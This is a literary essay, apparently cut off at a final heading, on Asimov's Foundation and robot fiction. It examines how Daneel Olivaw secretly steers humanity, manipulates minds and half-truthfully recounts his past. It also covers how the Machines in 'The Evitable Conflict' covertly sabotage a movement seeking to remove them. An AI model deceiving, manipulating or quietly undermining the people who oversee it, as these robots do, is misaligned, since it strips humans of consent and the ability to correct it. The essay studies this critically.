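Daneel's deceit is hardest to excuse toward the people he relies on, and he once made the argument against it himself. In the first chapter of *Robots and Empire*, Gladia suggests that specialists might one day clear out his brain and put back only the important memories. He asks, "Would I be asked to agree to such treatment?" She assures him that he would, and he says he would refuse unless his memory had actually failed, because he can't risk losing his memories of Baley. Daneel understood why someone would want to be consulted before anybody altered his mind, but the Zeroth Law allows him to alter human minds without asking whenever he thinks humanity requires it.

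### A ruler who stays out of sight

Daneel's best reply is that he wants nothing for himself, which brings him close to being the kind of cosmic altruist the Speakers laughed at. The Speakers are preparing a ruling class that they expect their own successors to join, while Daneel has no descendants to promote and does not want robots to rule. He gives up his position as First Minister, although it makes him more powerful than almost anyone alive. He is working towards a society that can do without robots, including him.

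Inaba (2023), in *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, finds the same pattern in Asimov's robots generally. As they reflect on what it means to protect people, they tend to build a clever, benevolent totalitarian regime with themselves as dictators. When they see that their care is making people weak, they withdraw so that humanity can take the initiative and flourish. But they can't accept the risk that humanity might decline completely or die out. Daneel therefore watches in secret and intervenes when he thinks it necessary.

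This explains why a robot devoted to human independence would spend twenty thousand years interfering with it. He believes people need to run their own affairs, but he is also forbidden to let them fail badly. Hiding lets him give them experience of self-government while he keeps the power to overrule them. Inaba's word "withdraw" is generous, however. The robots disappear from view, but Daneel, as Demerzel, was running the galaxy's government, and he had withdrawn only in the sense that nobody knew he was a robot.

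Daneel's hidden guidance also weakens the claim that he is working to make himself unnecessary. A parent who secretly pays a grown child's debts may sincerely want the child to be independent, but the child will never learn to manage money that way. Each time Daneel prevents a disaster, people lose a chance to find out whether they could have coped. He therefore gets no evidence that it is safe to stop, and the Zeroth Law does not allow him to stop just to find out.

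Still, Daneel does not claim to know everything humanity needs. He lets a human being decide whether the whole galaxy should become one mind.

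## Trevize's choice of Galaxia and his meeting with Daneel

That human being is Golan Trevize, and he does not want the job. In chapter 17 of *Foundation's Edge*, an old Gaian called Dom tells him that Gaia used "a hundred gentle manipulations" to bring him to the planet. Two chapters later, still angry, he tells Bliss, the young Gaian woman travelling with him, "I am not my own master!" and asks why nobody else among a quintillion people would do. On Terminus he had said much the same about the Second Foundation, which he wanted to destroy.

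Gaia picked Trevize for what its agent Sura Novi calls his "talent for rightness". He is occasionally sure of something on too little evidence and turns out to be right. Neither he nor Gaia can explain how he does it. Bliss says in chapter 19 that Gaia does not dare adjust him, because an altered Trevize would be worth no more to it than anyone else. So when he loses his temper, Gaia has to beg him to calm down, even though it is a planet-wide mind that can seize a ship in space.

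Trevize can evidently be certain and wrong, which is worrying because he is about to decide the galaxy's future on the basis of his certainty. In chapter 20 he tells Bliss he knows she is a robot, citing his gift, and she refuses to confirm or deny it. In the next book he tells Daneel he suspected from the start that the Gaians were robots, and Daneel answers that they are human beings.

### Three offers

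When Trevize's ship arrives near Gaia, Mayor Branno, Speaker Gendibal and Novi are in a stand-off that leaves all three unable to act. Each argues for a different future.

Branno offers a Second Empire under the First Foundation, five centuries early. Novi predicts that such an empire would live by war and die by war, like the first one. Branno replies that free people should decide this for themselves, and that even defeat would be better than "meaningless security as a cog in a machine". She asks Trevize not to punish a whole federation because she once arrested him. Her defence of free will is awkward because she jailed him for speaking in the Council. But Terminus holds elections and might later get a better mayor, a possibility neither of her rivals can offer.

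Gendibal offers peace under the Seldon Plan. He says that not one decade in tens of thousands of years has passed without bloodshed somewhere in the galaxy. The Second Foundation would end this and still keep people as individuals, instead of putting them on a level with grass and bacteria. He calls its members "guides, not despots". Novi answers that they would create a paternal empire and a dead end, and asks whether the Speakers are free of hatred and ambition. He admits that they are not, but says that they all obey a decision once it is made. His promise never to hamper anyone's free will is harder to believe, since he had recently thought of adjusting Novi to make her content as a farmer's wife.

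Novi offers Galaxia, in which every inhabited planet, every star and every wisp of gas would join in one shared life. The best argument for it is that the first two futures each leave one group of human beings in charge of the rest, while a complete Galaxia would have no separate groups. Gendibal mutters that it will make new mistakes in place of the old ones. Novi says that Gaia has had thousands of years to work those out, and Gendibal points out that it has never done so on the scale of a galaxy.

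In *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, Mark Rosenfelder observes that none of the serious candidates would give individuals as much freedom and responsibility as possible, and that each features some group that knows better. He exempts Gaia's treatment of its own people, but not its treatment of everyone else. The list, which Gaia drew up, also lacks an obvious fourth option: telling the public about all three and letting people argue. Trevize never asks for other options.

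Gaia could overpower both Foundations but will not, because it lives by a version of the First Law that covers all life. It must not harm life or let it come to harm, and it cannot tell whether acting or waiting would do less damage. It also cannot put the question off, because within a generation the shield Terminus is developing would keep out even Gaia, and Gendibal, who has a taste for physical power, would soon be First Speaker. Gaia therefore lures Terminus and Gendibal into moving too early.

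### The refundable choice

Trevize makes his choice through the computer on his ship, the *Far Star*. The computer can add his will to any of the three sides. He asks what will happen if he doesn't choose, and Novi says that he must. His companion, the historian Janov Pelorat, finds all three futures frightening, but recalls once saying that the turning galaxy looked like a living thing. At that moment Trevize is sure. He quickly puts his hands on the controls, to give himself no time for doubt, and chooses Galaxia.

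Afterwards Trevize tells Dom that he used ordinary reasoning, not a mystic gift. Whichever Foundation won would have immediately conquered the other and Gaia, and nobody could have undone that if it was a mistake. Choosing Galaxia sent both Foundations home thinking they had won something small. It also left time to change course, because Galaxia will take generations or even centuries to build.

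The principle of preferring a reversible choice is sound. If you had no idea which of three futures was best, an irreversible choice would be right one time in three. A reversible one does better, as long as you learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. But this is an argument for delay. It would support any scheme that was slow enough, and it leaves open which future to choose.

### "I don't enjoy being a black box"

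*Foundation and Earth* (Asimov, 1986) opens with Trevize asking Dom, "Why did I do it?" He had already explained his choice to Dom in the previous book, so the two books don't quite fit together here. The likeliest way to reconcile them is that he chose Galaxia as the safest option because it could be reversed, and now he wants to know whether it was right. He feels that it was, but he hates it because he does not want to be a part that a larger organism can discard for the good of the whole. Gaia is content to rely on his judgment because it works, but Trevize wants to understand how he reached it. He is convinced that he will find his reason on Earth, whose location somebody has hidden.

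Dom tells Trevize that he is free to change his mind. Bliss adds that if he decides against Gaia, it will not grow into Galaxia or even remain Gaia. Trevize asks whether they would all cheerfully agree to die. She answers that it would come to that, though perhaps not entirely cheerfully. He replies that nothing could better convince him that Gaia is a horror.

Bliss joins Trevize on the voyage, and they quarrel for most of it. His first complaint is that he would have no privacy. All of Gaia can hear whatever she hears aboard ship, and even the walls of its houses are faintly aware of it. Bliss can't understand why anyone would want thoughts that nobody else senses. He also misses dissent. History's great rebels held minority views and sometimes won, and he doubts that a single organism could tolerate much of that. Bliss says that Gaia does have internal conflicts. When she keeps him waiting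 because she and Dom had to discuss something, she explains that two parts of Gaia can interpret the same facts differently, just as the right and left hands do different jobs.

Pelorat argues from biology that if single cells could think, they would surely have dreaded joining together into an animal, and they would have been wrong, since no cell could imagine a human brain. Trevize answers that people, unlike cells, have minds to lose. This is his best reply in the debate. It shows that we can't judge from the example of cells what people would lose by joining a larger mind, though it doesn't show that the larger mind would be worse.

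Sharing Gaia's consciousness also brings pleasure. Bliss sometimes lets Pelorat do it for a minute, and he could weep when she shuts him out again. Trevize thinks he sounds like an addict. Pelorat says a longer union would damage the brain of an "Isolate", the Gaian word for a separate person, and that after five or ten minutes the damage would be permanent. He is too old to adapt, and so is Trevize, at thirty-two. If that holds for adults generally, hardly anyone alive when Trevize chooses Galaxia could ever join it, and its members will be people who grow up within it.

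Bliss makes her strongest argument in chapter 8. Trevize has noticed that keeping in touch with Gaia across space exhausts her, whereas he would still be Golan Trevize even if he were dying alone in space. She replies that being warm-blooded also takes extra energy. A tortoise needs less food than a human being and can live longer, but nobody would choose to be one. She adds that Galaxia would need almost none of this effort, because no part would ever be far from the others.

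In chapter 1, Trevize and Bliss argue about Gaia's records. Gaia's memory goes back 15,000 years, but the planet is at least 3,000 years older than that, and no earlier documents remain. Bliss supposes that Gaia found them unimportant and let them decay, and she says it must be so. Trevize replies that he is not part of Gaia and need not share its assumptions, and he guesses that somebody removed them. He was probably right, since Daneel says in chapter 21 that his robots cleared references to Earth from the galaxy's archives. Trevize questioned a comfortable explanation that a billion linked minds had accepted, which is good evidence for keeping some people outside the group mind.

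### Aurora, Solaria and Alpha

The search for Earth takes them to several old human worlds, and three of these bear on the quarrel. Aurora, where Daneel was built, once led the Spacer worlds but is now deserted. The ecosystem its people built is breaking down without them, and the descendants of their pet dogs hunt in packs and nearly kill Trevize. Gaia's people could hardly abandon their planet like this, because they are part of it. Bliss saves Trevize by raising the dogs' fear until they run, which makes it harder for him to look down on mentalics.

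Solaria's few inhabitants live alone on enormous estates, can't bear one another's presence, and have redesigned themselves as hermaphrodites so that they need no partners. Organs in their brains let them channel energy, which powers their estates and can also kill. They are required to kill any visitor. One of them, Sarton Bander, tries to execute the travellers, and Bliss accidentally kills Bander while deflecting the attack. The travellers then find Bander's child, Fallom, whom Bliss decides to call "her", and take her with them because the other Solarians would kill her as surplus. Bliss has a point if a society of perfectly free individuals looks like this, but Trevize could fairly answer that he never asked for such isolation, since he likes company and only wants to be able to leave it.

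The people of Alpha, a watery planet with one inhabited island, seem the most pleasant of the three. They live in a close community and welcome the visitors warmly, but they plan to kill them with a disease so that nobody will learn where the island is. The visitors escape only because a woman who has grown fond of Trevize warns him. Closeness within a group evidently doesn't guarantee kindness to outsiders. This helps the case for Galaxia, since a community that included everyone in the galaxy would have no outsiders there. Anyone beyond the galaxy would still be an outsider, though, and that is where Trevize eventually places his enemies.

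### The robot on the Moon

Earth turns out to be radioactive and dead. Trevize goes on to its unusually large Moon, and Bliss detects a mind beneath the surface that is neither human nor quite robotic. Pelorat is delighted at the thought of "something new", and as Trevize repeats the words, his spirits rise and he has an idea.

In chapter 20 Asimov describes the landing as a sort of seduction. Joy fills everyone on board. Trevize has one sane thought, that it is strange for someone who took such trouble to keep people away to be drawing them in now, but joy overwhelms it. When the ship flies itself towards a cliff, he feels no alarm, only euphoria at "having the weight of responsibility taken away from him". The cliff opens, and everybody hurries outside without checking whether there is any air. A tall, grave man with bronze hair, Daneel Olivaw, greets them. Fallom runs to him, crying the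 name of Jemby, the robot that brought her up. He says that she is more perceptive than the others think, because he is a robot too.

As the next chapter begins, Trevize suspects that Daneel imposed the euphoria on him. He never raises the matter, and Daneel never mentions it.

Daneel says that he is twenty thousand years old and must speak the truth. Trevize can believe him, or decide that he is a lying man or a robot with false memories. Much of the history Daneel then recounts is familiar, but he adds that he placed robots around the galaxy to influence "a person here a person there", and that he turned to psychohistory only as a second-best plan when Gaia seemed likely to fail. He says that the Three Laws always held him back, and that he did not succeed often or by much.

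Daneel's account has some gaps. He says that he and Giskard came to prevent Earth from becoming radioactive and "failed, in a way", but in *Robots and Empire* Giskard chose to let it happen. Daneel also credits Giskard with the Zeroth Law, which Daneel himself announced in that book. The error about the Zeroth Law may be only a slip of Asimov's. The one about Earth matters more, because Trevize is told that Daneel tried to save the planet but not that Daneel's partner sacrificed it. Daneel's claim that he has to be truthful also fits badly with his deception of Seldon, although Asimov had not yet written that story.

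Daneel admits to some interference with the voyage. Through Bliss, he made two women, one on the planet Comporellon and one on Alpha, look more favourably on Trevize so that he could travel on. Trevize says ruefully that he ought to have known it wasn't his own charm. Daneel replies that in considerable part it was, since he had only strengthened an impulse both women already felt. He also eased some of the strain on Bliss's mind when she dealt with the dogs and with Bander. He does not admit to influencing Trevize's own mind. Later, when Bliss wants to hear the final verdict, Daneel tells Trevize to give it and adds that Trevize's mind, "as Gaia is aware, is untouched".

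If the euphoria was Daneel's work, that can be true only in a narrow sense. He may mean that nobody altered Trevize's judgement about Galaxia, and perhaps nobody did. But Gaia can't vouch for this, because Daneel has just explained that Gaia cannot know what he knows, though he has access to all its knowledge. He guides Gaia secretly from outside it, and Bliss, who had assured Trevize that Gaia hides nothing and tells no lies, did not know he was there.

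Like Gaia, Daneel needed a human being to decide because the Laws would not let him make a decision that might harm humanity. He had made smaller decisions of that kind for twenty thousand years, so this scruple came late, but it is consistent with the distress that uncertainty causes him. He could not calculate the harm, so he looked for somebody who could decide without calculating it.

### A brain for Daneel

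Trevize assumes Daneel brought him there to confirm his choice. Daneel says confirmation is no longer enough, because he is dying. He has replaced his brain five times, and each new one was more powerful and less stable. The first lasted over ten thousand years. The present one has ten million times its capacity, but is only six hundred years old and already failing. He cannot design a sixth. Without him, Gaia would take far too long to build Galaxia.

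Daneel therefore wants to merge with a human brain, which the Three Laws do not bind. Trevize asks whether the human partner would lose its individuality, and Daneel says yes. Trevize refuses at once. Daneel reminds him that he has just called Galaxia essential, and Trevize replies that he might give up his individuality along with everyone else, but never while the rest of the galaxy kept theirs. Rosenfelder calls Trevize's position on Gaia "weaselly", because Trevize thinks it the best solution but doesn't want to be part of it. That is a little unfair, since giving up his individuality alone would be different from giving it up along with everyone else. But Trevize also knows that he will die long before everyone else gives up theirs.

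Pelorat gladly offers to merge with Daneel. He has spent his life studying legends about Earth, and the merger would give him twenty thousand years of memories. Daneel declines because Pelorat's brain would last only two or three more decades. He also rejects Bliss, since merging with her would mean merging with Gaia. He wants Fallom, who is young, can channel energy and may live for three or four centuries.

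Everyone except Fallom gets the chance to say yes or no. She believes that Daneel is her lost Jemby and that the grounds of his house are her home on Solaria, and she thanks Bliss for bringing her back. Asimov doesn't show anyone explaining to her what the merger will do. Bliss, who has come to love her, says bitterly that Daneel must have steered them to Solaria for the child and made Bliss attached to her so that Bliss would protect her. Trevize thinks Daneel may simply have used an opportunity, and may only have strengthened feelings Bliss already had. He then asks where else Fallom could be so happy. This is a reasonable question, but the Second Foundation might have asked something similar about Arcadia Darell, whom it adjusted as a baby.

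### The missing axiom

Bliss insists on hearing the decision from Trevize himself. He asks which answer she would like, since a decision against Galaxia might get Fallom back. She says she wants only the truth. He chooses Galaxia and explains why.

Since Trevize had chosen Galaxia over the Seldon Plan, he felt he must have sensed some flaw in the Plan. All he knew of the Plan was psychohistory's two axioms, that the population is very large and that it does not know the predictions. In chapter 8 he had wondered aloud about a third requirement, so obvious that nobody ever stated it. On the way down to the Moon he realized that psychohistory also assumes human beings are the only intelligent species whose actions matter. If another kind of mind affected events, the equations would no longer describe what happened.

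Pelorat objects that the assumption is true. Robots are human creations and Gaia is a robot's creation, and both must yield to human will, as they have just yielded to Trevize's. Trevize agrees that the assumption holds in this galaxy, but points out that there are billions of others. In one of them, a single species may have beaten all its rivals and begun to look beyond its own galaxy. Such invaders would find ways to exploit humans' constant readiness to turn on each other. Trevize concludes that Galaxia is the only true defence because it could not be divided.

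The first half of this argument is clever and identifies a real gap, since Seldon could not have predicted an invasion from Andromeda with his mathematics any more than he predicted the Mule. The second half is much weaker. Trevize has no evidence that the invaders exist. He also starts from his choice of Galaxia and infers a flaw that would justify it, which makes sense only if his intuition is never wrong. And a gap in psychohistory doesn't imply one particular remedy. Separate worlds might form an alliance, or stay scattered so that no single attack could reach them all.

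A shared mind may also be able to turn against itself. The Mule came from Gaia. In *Foundation's Edge*, Dom calls him "an aberrant" who left, and says Gaia had naively thought this impossible. An invader with mental powers like the Mule's might even prefer to face one great mind rather than a quintillion small ones.

Trevize ends with the reassurance that no invader has come in all of human history, and that this need only continue for a few more centuries, which he puts at about one ten-thousandth of the age of civilisation. That fraction is far too small. One ten-thousandth of twenty or thirty thousand years is two or three years, and a few centuries are closer to one or two hundredths of that time. By a common rule of thumb, something that has not happened in T years has a chance of about t/(T + t) of happening in the next t years. After 20,000 years without an invasion, the chance of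 one would be about 2% in the next 400 years and about half in the next 20,000. So there is probably time to build Galaxia, and also to ask people whether they want it.

Trevize adds that it isn't as though the enemy were already among them. He then feels a twinge of trouble and forces himself to ignore it, although Gaia values him for his hunches. In the last sentence of the book, he does not look down at Fallom, whose "brooding eyes" are resting on him. Asimov calls her "hermaphroditic, transductive, different". If her people have changed enough to count as another species, the third axiom has already failed within the Galaxy, and the next guide of humanity will be half Solarian. Rosenfelder takes the ending as a hint of two menaces, Fallom and the aliens outside the Galaxy. He doubts that Asimov meant Gaia to be his last word, but Asimov never wrote a sequel.

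### How deferential are they?

The word "deference" describes Pelorat best. His face shines when he learns who Daneel is, and within minutes he is willing to give Daneel his mind. Bliss, close to despair, accuses Daneel of using her. She gives way because she can think of no better home for Fallom, and perhaps because Pelorat has told her that Daneel is still more powerful than Gaia.

Trevize is harder to classify. He orders Daneel to tell the truth, calls the whole search a "charade", and asks why Daneel couldn't have left him and the galaxy alone. He refuses the one thing Daneel asks of him personally. Reger says that meeting Daneel eases Trevize's worries about Galaxia, but Trevize had the idea that settles them before they met, and he presents it as his own. In manner, Daneel defers to Trevize more than Trevize defers to him, calling him "sir" throughout and waiting for his verdict.

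Yet Trevize never disputes Daneel's right to have guided anyone. He doesn't tell Daneel to stop or suggest informing the public, and he helps persuade Bliss not to resist over Fallom. He has reasons for agreeing with Daneel's goal for humanity, and he accepts Daneel's methods, though perhaps with some reluctance.

### One vote for a quintillion people

*Asimov's galactic search for the planet Earth*, a November 1986 review in The Christian Science Monitor, notes that Trevize "alone had made the fateful decision". Nobody had authorised him to decide the future of twenty-five million worlds. Voters had elected him to a council on Terminus, and he was in exile when he made the choice.

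Gaia might reply that it never wanted Trevize's consent on anyone's behalf. Bliss tells him that his vote matters only as "an indication of the truth". On this view he needs no mandate, because he is only detecting the right answer. But whether people should give up separate lives depends partly on what they want, and even if Trevize is right about what would be best for them, he can't waive their right to decide for themselves.

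Asking everyone would have been difficult during a stand-off between warships, but it would be much easier over the centuries that Galaxia needs. Trevize counted this slowness in Galaxia's favour, yet it also removes the best excuse for not asking, which nobody mentions during the meeting on the Moon.

Consent given later would not mean much either. In *Foundation's Edge* Dom proudly tells Trevize that life on Gaia is "our own choice" and that nobody forced it on the Gaians from outside. But Daneel says he had the equivalent of the Laws of Robotics built firmly into people's brains so that they would value a shared mind above their own individuality. The Gaians are sincerely content, as Han Pritcher was sincerely loyal to the Mule. If Galaxia needs the same cast of mind, its members will be made in a way that almost guarantees their approval.

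### Did he choose freely?

Gaia brought Trevize to the decision by design. That alone doesn't make the decision Gaia's, but Gaia also influenced how he made it. It fixed the list of options, let its own agent describe the two alternatives to Gaia's own before their supporters could speak, and would not accept an abstention. Bliss did not adjust Trevize's mind, but she did adjust that of Pelorat, the friend he was listening to. She later admits to Trevize that Pelorat had many thoughts in his mind when he made his remark about the living galaxy, and that she smoothed the way for only that one.

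Trevize tells her that he would have decided the same way whatever Pelorat had said. We have only his word for this, but his dislike of the result is better evidence. The people whom mentalics adjust in these books usually end up contented, while Trevize complains about his choice for an entire novel and crosses the galaxy looking for a reason to accept it. Anyone who had tampered with him to make him choose Galaxia would probably not have left him hating it.

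The confirmation on the Moon is more doubtful than the original choice. The crucial idea comes to Trevize with a sudden lift of his spirits, while Daneel is already reaching out to Bliss and shortly before the wave of joy that Trevize later thinks Daneel caused. Trevize also says that Daneel's wish for a Solarian child may have helped to drive his search. The idea grew naturally out of the conversation in chapter 8, so Daneel need not have planted it. But Trevize had wanted to know that he was right, not just feel it, and his proof came when it was very hard to tell the difference.

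### Could anyone undo Galaxia?

Trevize can reverse his choice while he is alive. According to Pelorat, a single word from Trevize would end Daneel's labours and Gaia's development. But Trevize is thirty-two, and Galaxia will take centuries. The representatives of both Foundations have gone home with their memories of Gaia erased, so after his death perhaps nobody outside Gaia will know that there is a choice to reverse. Gaia might look for another person with his gift, as Bliss suggests in *Foundation's Edge*, but Gaia would again decide whom to ask and when.

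The choice will also eventually become permanent for the people inside Galaxia. A grown Gaian can shut out the rest of the planet for a short time, but Bliss asks who would want to live that way even for an hour. A galaxy full of people who felt as she does would never vote to separate. Trevize's argument therefore gets a little weaker with every generation that Gaia absorbs. He weakens it further on the Moon, when he announces that he has no more doubts and leaves Daneel with the means to complete Galaxia.

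### What becomes of the Second Empire

Reger reads Galaxia as the end point of an argument Asimov made throughout his life. In Asimov's fiction, nations give way to regions, regions to a world government, and worlds to an empire, with some setbacks. In his 1987 magazine editorial "Unification", Asimov wrote that somebody was bound to govern him, and that he preferred a distant bureaucrat to the neighbourhood bully. He had already imagined a merged humanity in his 1956 story "The Last Question". Reger argues that Galaxia completes the movement towards unity without the authoritarian structure of an empire, because its members live in harmony while keeping their individual awareness.

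This explains well why the idea attracted Asimov, but it is too generous to Galaxia. An empire is authoritarian because its subjects can't refuse, and the people Gaia means to absorb can't refuse either, because they have never heard of Gaia. They would also lose the freedom to resent their rulers, which an empire's subjects keep.

Reviewing *Foundation's Edge* for *White Dwarf* in 1983, David Langford complained that rejecting the peaceful Galactic Empire, presumably for its fascist overtones, turned the original trilogy into "pointless chronicles of misguided effort". He liked *Foundation and Earth* a little better for its big ideas and descriptions, but thought its stereotypes and lecturing outweighed them. In a later column on his website Ansible, he was more sympathetic to the motive, imagining that Asimov, a liberal, had long had misgivings about a utopia run by a self-perpetuating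 oligarchy of mind masters. He also enjoyed the irony that a sceptic who scoffed at conspiracy theories had ended up giving human history to a conspiracy of benevolent robots.

His complaint is partly right. Novi says that the Seldon Plan will continue during the centuries in which Gaia prepares Galaxia, so the two Foundations will still spare people a good deal of war and misery, which matters to anyone who cared mainly about the dark age. But Salvor Hardin, Toran Darell and the fifty agents who gave themselves up on Terminus all believed that they were helping to build a Second Empire, and under Trevize's choice that empire will at best be a temporary stage on the way to Galaxia. Branno and Gendibal are still working for the Second Empire. Pelorat and Trevize know better, but when Trevize remarks that they could tell people, Pelorat says that Bliss thinks nobody would believe them. Trevize,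 who began by trying to tell the Council on Terminus that somebody was secretly steering its history, has helped to choose where that history leads and has told nobody at home by the time he leaves the Moon.

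## Why one exposure brings hostility and the other deference

The contrast between Terminus and the Moon is less sharp than it looks, because no society in the saga ever judges Daneel. Trevize, Pelorat, Bliss and the child Fallom hear his account, but the galaxy's public never learns that he exists. The public on Terminus does know about the Second Foundation, and most people are counting on it. In chapter 19 of *Second Foundation* ("End of War"), Jole Turbor, one of the hunters, is working as a war correspondent and interviews a volunteer sailor, Fennel Leemor. Leemor says that if things got too bad, he would expect the Second Foundation to step in. When Turbor asks, with a slight curl of the lip, whether he is counting on that, Leemor answers "Well, doesn't everyone?" in honest surprise.

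In the next chapter, Turbor reports that morale on the enemy world of Kalgan had collapsed because even people there were sure the Second Foundation would sooner or later help the First. So when people in these books hear about a hidden guide, they most often rely on it.

Only a handful of people on Terminus wanted their guides gone, and only a handful on the Moon let theirs carry on, although Trevize refused the one personal favour Daneel asked of him. Mayor Branno, Speaker Gendibal and Hari Seldon also discover hidden guides, which gives a few more cases to compare. But the possible causes can't be separated using the saga alone, because they occur together. The guides people hate are mostly human, and the one they accept is a robot from the later books who says he wants nothing for himself. Two of Asimov's other works do separate these causes.

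### Machines that decline to explain

"The Evitable Conflict" is a robot story with no connection to the Foundation. Inventaire's *The Evitable Conflict* dates its first appearance to the June 1950 issue of *Astounding*. The same magazine, under the same editor, had published the last instalment of the hunt for the Second Foundation five months earlier.

In the retelling by Deseret News, the year is 2052 and supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy. They obey the Three Laws of Robotics and have ended famine and unemployment. Then small errors appear. A steel producer makes too much, and work on a canal in Mexico falls behind. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, a movement that wants people to take back control, are disobeying the Machines in order to discredit them. He considers outlawing the movement and consults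 Susan Calvin, who studies the psychology of robots.

Calvin concludes that the Machines are making the errors on purpose. The losses fall on firms and officials linked to the Society and are just large enough to weaken it. The Machines have worked out that humanity needs them, so they treat people who want to remove them as a danger to everyone. Calvin extends the First Law to humanity as a whole, which is Daneel's Zeroth Law, thirty-five years before *Robots and Empire*.

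Byerley had asked a Machine about the errors, and it answered that the matter admitted of no explanation. Calvin thinks the Machines keep their guidance secret to spare people's pride, which the First Law forbids them to hurt.

Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it "never had any, really," because people were always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war. He finds this horrible and she finds it wonderful. Deseret News points out that Asimov stops there and leaves the reader to decide. The story is useful here because it shows two people in the same conversation reacting in opposite ways to the same facts about the same guide.

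### The guardians of time

The guides in the 1955 novel *The End of Eternity* are human. Eternity is an organisation whose members live outside ordinary time and travel between centuries, altering history to reduce suffering. People in ordinary time know it as a trading concern and don't know that it rewrites their lives. Andrew Harlan, a Technician who makes these changes, once jammed a vehicle's clutch so that a young man missed a lecture. As a result, the man never became a solar engineer, an invention came ten years late, and a war in the next century did not happen. Nobody can object afterwards, because everyone remembers only the new history.

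Harlan already knows what his employers do. He turns against them when he falls in love with Noÿs Lambent, a woman from one of the centuries he works on, and fears that he will lose her. Eternity can exist only if a certain man travels back in time and helps to invent its technology, and Harlan sends this man to the wrong century. He then agrees to repair the damage if Noÿs can go with him to the year 1932. By the time they arrive, he has realised that she is an agent from the far future and means to shoot her.

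Noÿs tells Harlan that by removing danger from history, Eternity also removed the pressure that would have sent people to the stars. They went too late, found the galaxy already occupied, and eventually died out. She admits that her people have manipulated him. He lets her live and allows Eternity to vanish.

He therefore meets two sets of hidden guides, both human, and destroys one while accepting the other.

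### Nine reactions

The table lists the discoverers in order of publication, and Harlan appears twice. The third column gives the guide's aim as the discoverer understands it.

| Discoverer | Guide | Apparent aim | Discoverer's mind altered? | Does the guide offer a decision? | Power against the guide | Already on the guide's side? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darell, 1949–50 | Human | Control | Not detectably | No | Mind Static | Wants the same Second Empire | Hunts it |
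| Calvin, 1950 | Machines | Humanity's good | No | No | None | Yes | Welcomes it |
| Byerley, 1950 | Machines | Humanity's good | No | No | None in practice | Trusts the Machines as tools | Appalled |
| Harlan, on Eternity, 1955 | Human | Humanity's safety | No | No | Can prevent its founding | Has served it for years | Ends it |
| Harlan, on Noÿs's people, 1955 | Human | Humanity's survival | Deceived | Yes | A gun | No | Accepts |
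| Branno, 1982 | Human | To keep history on Seldon's timetable | Only afterwards | No | A shield and a fleet | Wants the Second Empire sooner | Prepares to attack |
| Gendibal, 1982 | Unknown to him | To make the decisions | Only afterwards | No | Mental powers | Serves the same Plan | Prepares to attack |
| Trevize, 1986 | Robot | Humanity's good | Doubtful | Yes | Can veto Galaxia | Yes, with misgivings | Largely accepts |
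| Seldon, 1988 | Robot | Humanity's good | He can't tell | A partnership | Can expose him | Yes | Accepts |

### Ruling or serving

The most obvious explanation is the guide's motive. Trevize and Gendibal both suspect that their guides are serving their own interests, whereas nobody on the Moon accuses Daneel of ambition.

In every case of acceptance in the table, the discoverer believes the guide is working for humanity. Byerley also believes this of the Machines and doesn't doubt their competence, but he is horrified because people no longer decide anything that matters. Harlan likewise knows that the members of Eternity mean well. On this evidence, trust in a guide's motives may be necessary for acceptance, but it is not sufficient.

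Darell is hard to classify because he shows so little curiosity about the Second Foundation's motives. In chapter 21, when Pelleas Anthor lies helpless in front of him, Darell asks whether Anthor belongs to the Second Foundation, where it is, what it has done in the past half-year and how many members it has. His mind is already made up, and he never asks what it is trying to achieve.

### What the guide did to their minds

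Daneel may have made Trevize and Seldon accept him by altering their minds, and nothing in the novels rules this out. But Asimov could also imagine willing acceptance without tampering. In "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines issue figures and instructions and can't alter minds, yet Calvin is delighted with them.

Tampering doesn't reliably produce deference, either. When Homir Munn's friends show him that somebody has altered his mind, he says, "I don't feel any different." Then he accuses them of conspiracy and becomes convinced they are going to kill him.

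Tampering might not have made Darell more hostile either. Before he tests his daughter's brain, he promises her that if she turns out to be different, the two of them will go back to Trantor and stop caring about the rest of the galaxy. Proof that the Second Foundation had tampered with his own child would have made Darell, the most determined of its hunters, give up the search. He would then have lived beside its headquarters without knowing it.

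Sci Phi Journal's *revisiting the foundation trilogy* (2017) suggests that the important difference is between masses and individuals. An intellectual like Asimov may have felt that "you may manipulate the masses, but do not dare to manipulate me." This fits Trevize's reactions. He hears about twenty thousand years of interference with humanity fairly calmly, but was furious to learn that Gaia had interfered with his own journey. The reviewer struggles to see a real distinction between the two kinds of manipulation, and Byerley evidently sees none. Although the Machines manage whole populations through production and employment, he is as upset as anyone in the saga whose mind a mentalic has touched.

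### Mind Static and a failing robot

Power seems to affect what people do with their resentment more than whether they feel any. Darell confronts his guides with a weapon, while Trevize meets a dying robot who needs help. Perhaps people fight a guide when they can win and defer when there is nothing to fear or nothing to be done, but they can resent a guide even when they are powerless against it. Darell hated the Second Foundation for years before he had any means of hurting it, and Byerley is appalled by Machines he can't resist.

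Having a good defence doesn't calm the people hunting the Second Foundation. By their last meeting, Mind Static protects the mayor's offices, the legislature and most of the important factories on Terminus. Turbor asks why it matters where the enemy lives, now that they have a perfect defence. Darell answers that they can't stand for ever with their fists doubled, "frantically staring in all directions for the unknown enemy." He wants to find the Second Foundation partly to end this constant watch. Trevize doesn't face the same uncertainty with Daneel, who is standing in front of him and answering his questions.

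A guide's weakness doesn't win much sympathy, either. Anthor, soaked in sweat, lies on a couch and begs for water and sleep. Darell gives him water and whiskey and questions him until he passes out. Trevize is gentler, but he won't give his own brain to the failing Daneel. Trevize can stop Galaxia with a word, so he has more power over Daneel's plans than Darell had over the Second Foundation's, and he uses it in Daneel's favour.

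### Wanting what the guide wants

Throughout Asimov's *Foundation and Earth*, Trevize is looking for a reason for a choice he has already made, so he is likely to welcome one when he finds it. To reject Daneel's project, he would have to admit that he had been wrong about the galaxy's future. Seldon had likewise committed himself to psychohistory before he learned who Hummin was.

This must explain a good deal about the two of them, but sharing a goal with a guide doesn't always help. Darell wants the Second Empire as much as the First Speaker does, and Gendibal has devoted his life to the Plan that the Anti-Mules are keeping on course. In both cases the shared goal increases the hostility, because it makes the guides rivals for control of the same empire. Trevize and Daneel can't compete for control, because Galaxia would have no rulers.

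Harlan doesn't fit at all. He destroys the organisation he has served since his youth, and he accepts a plan he heard about only minutes earlier.

### If the guide is a robot

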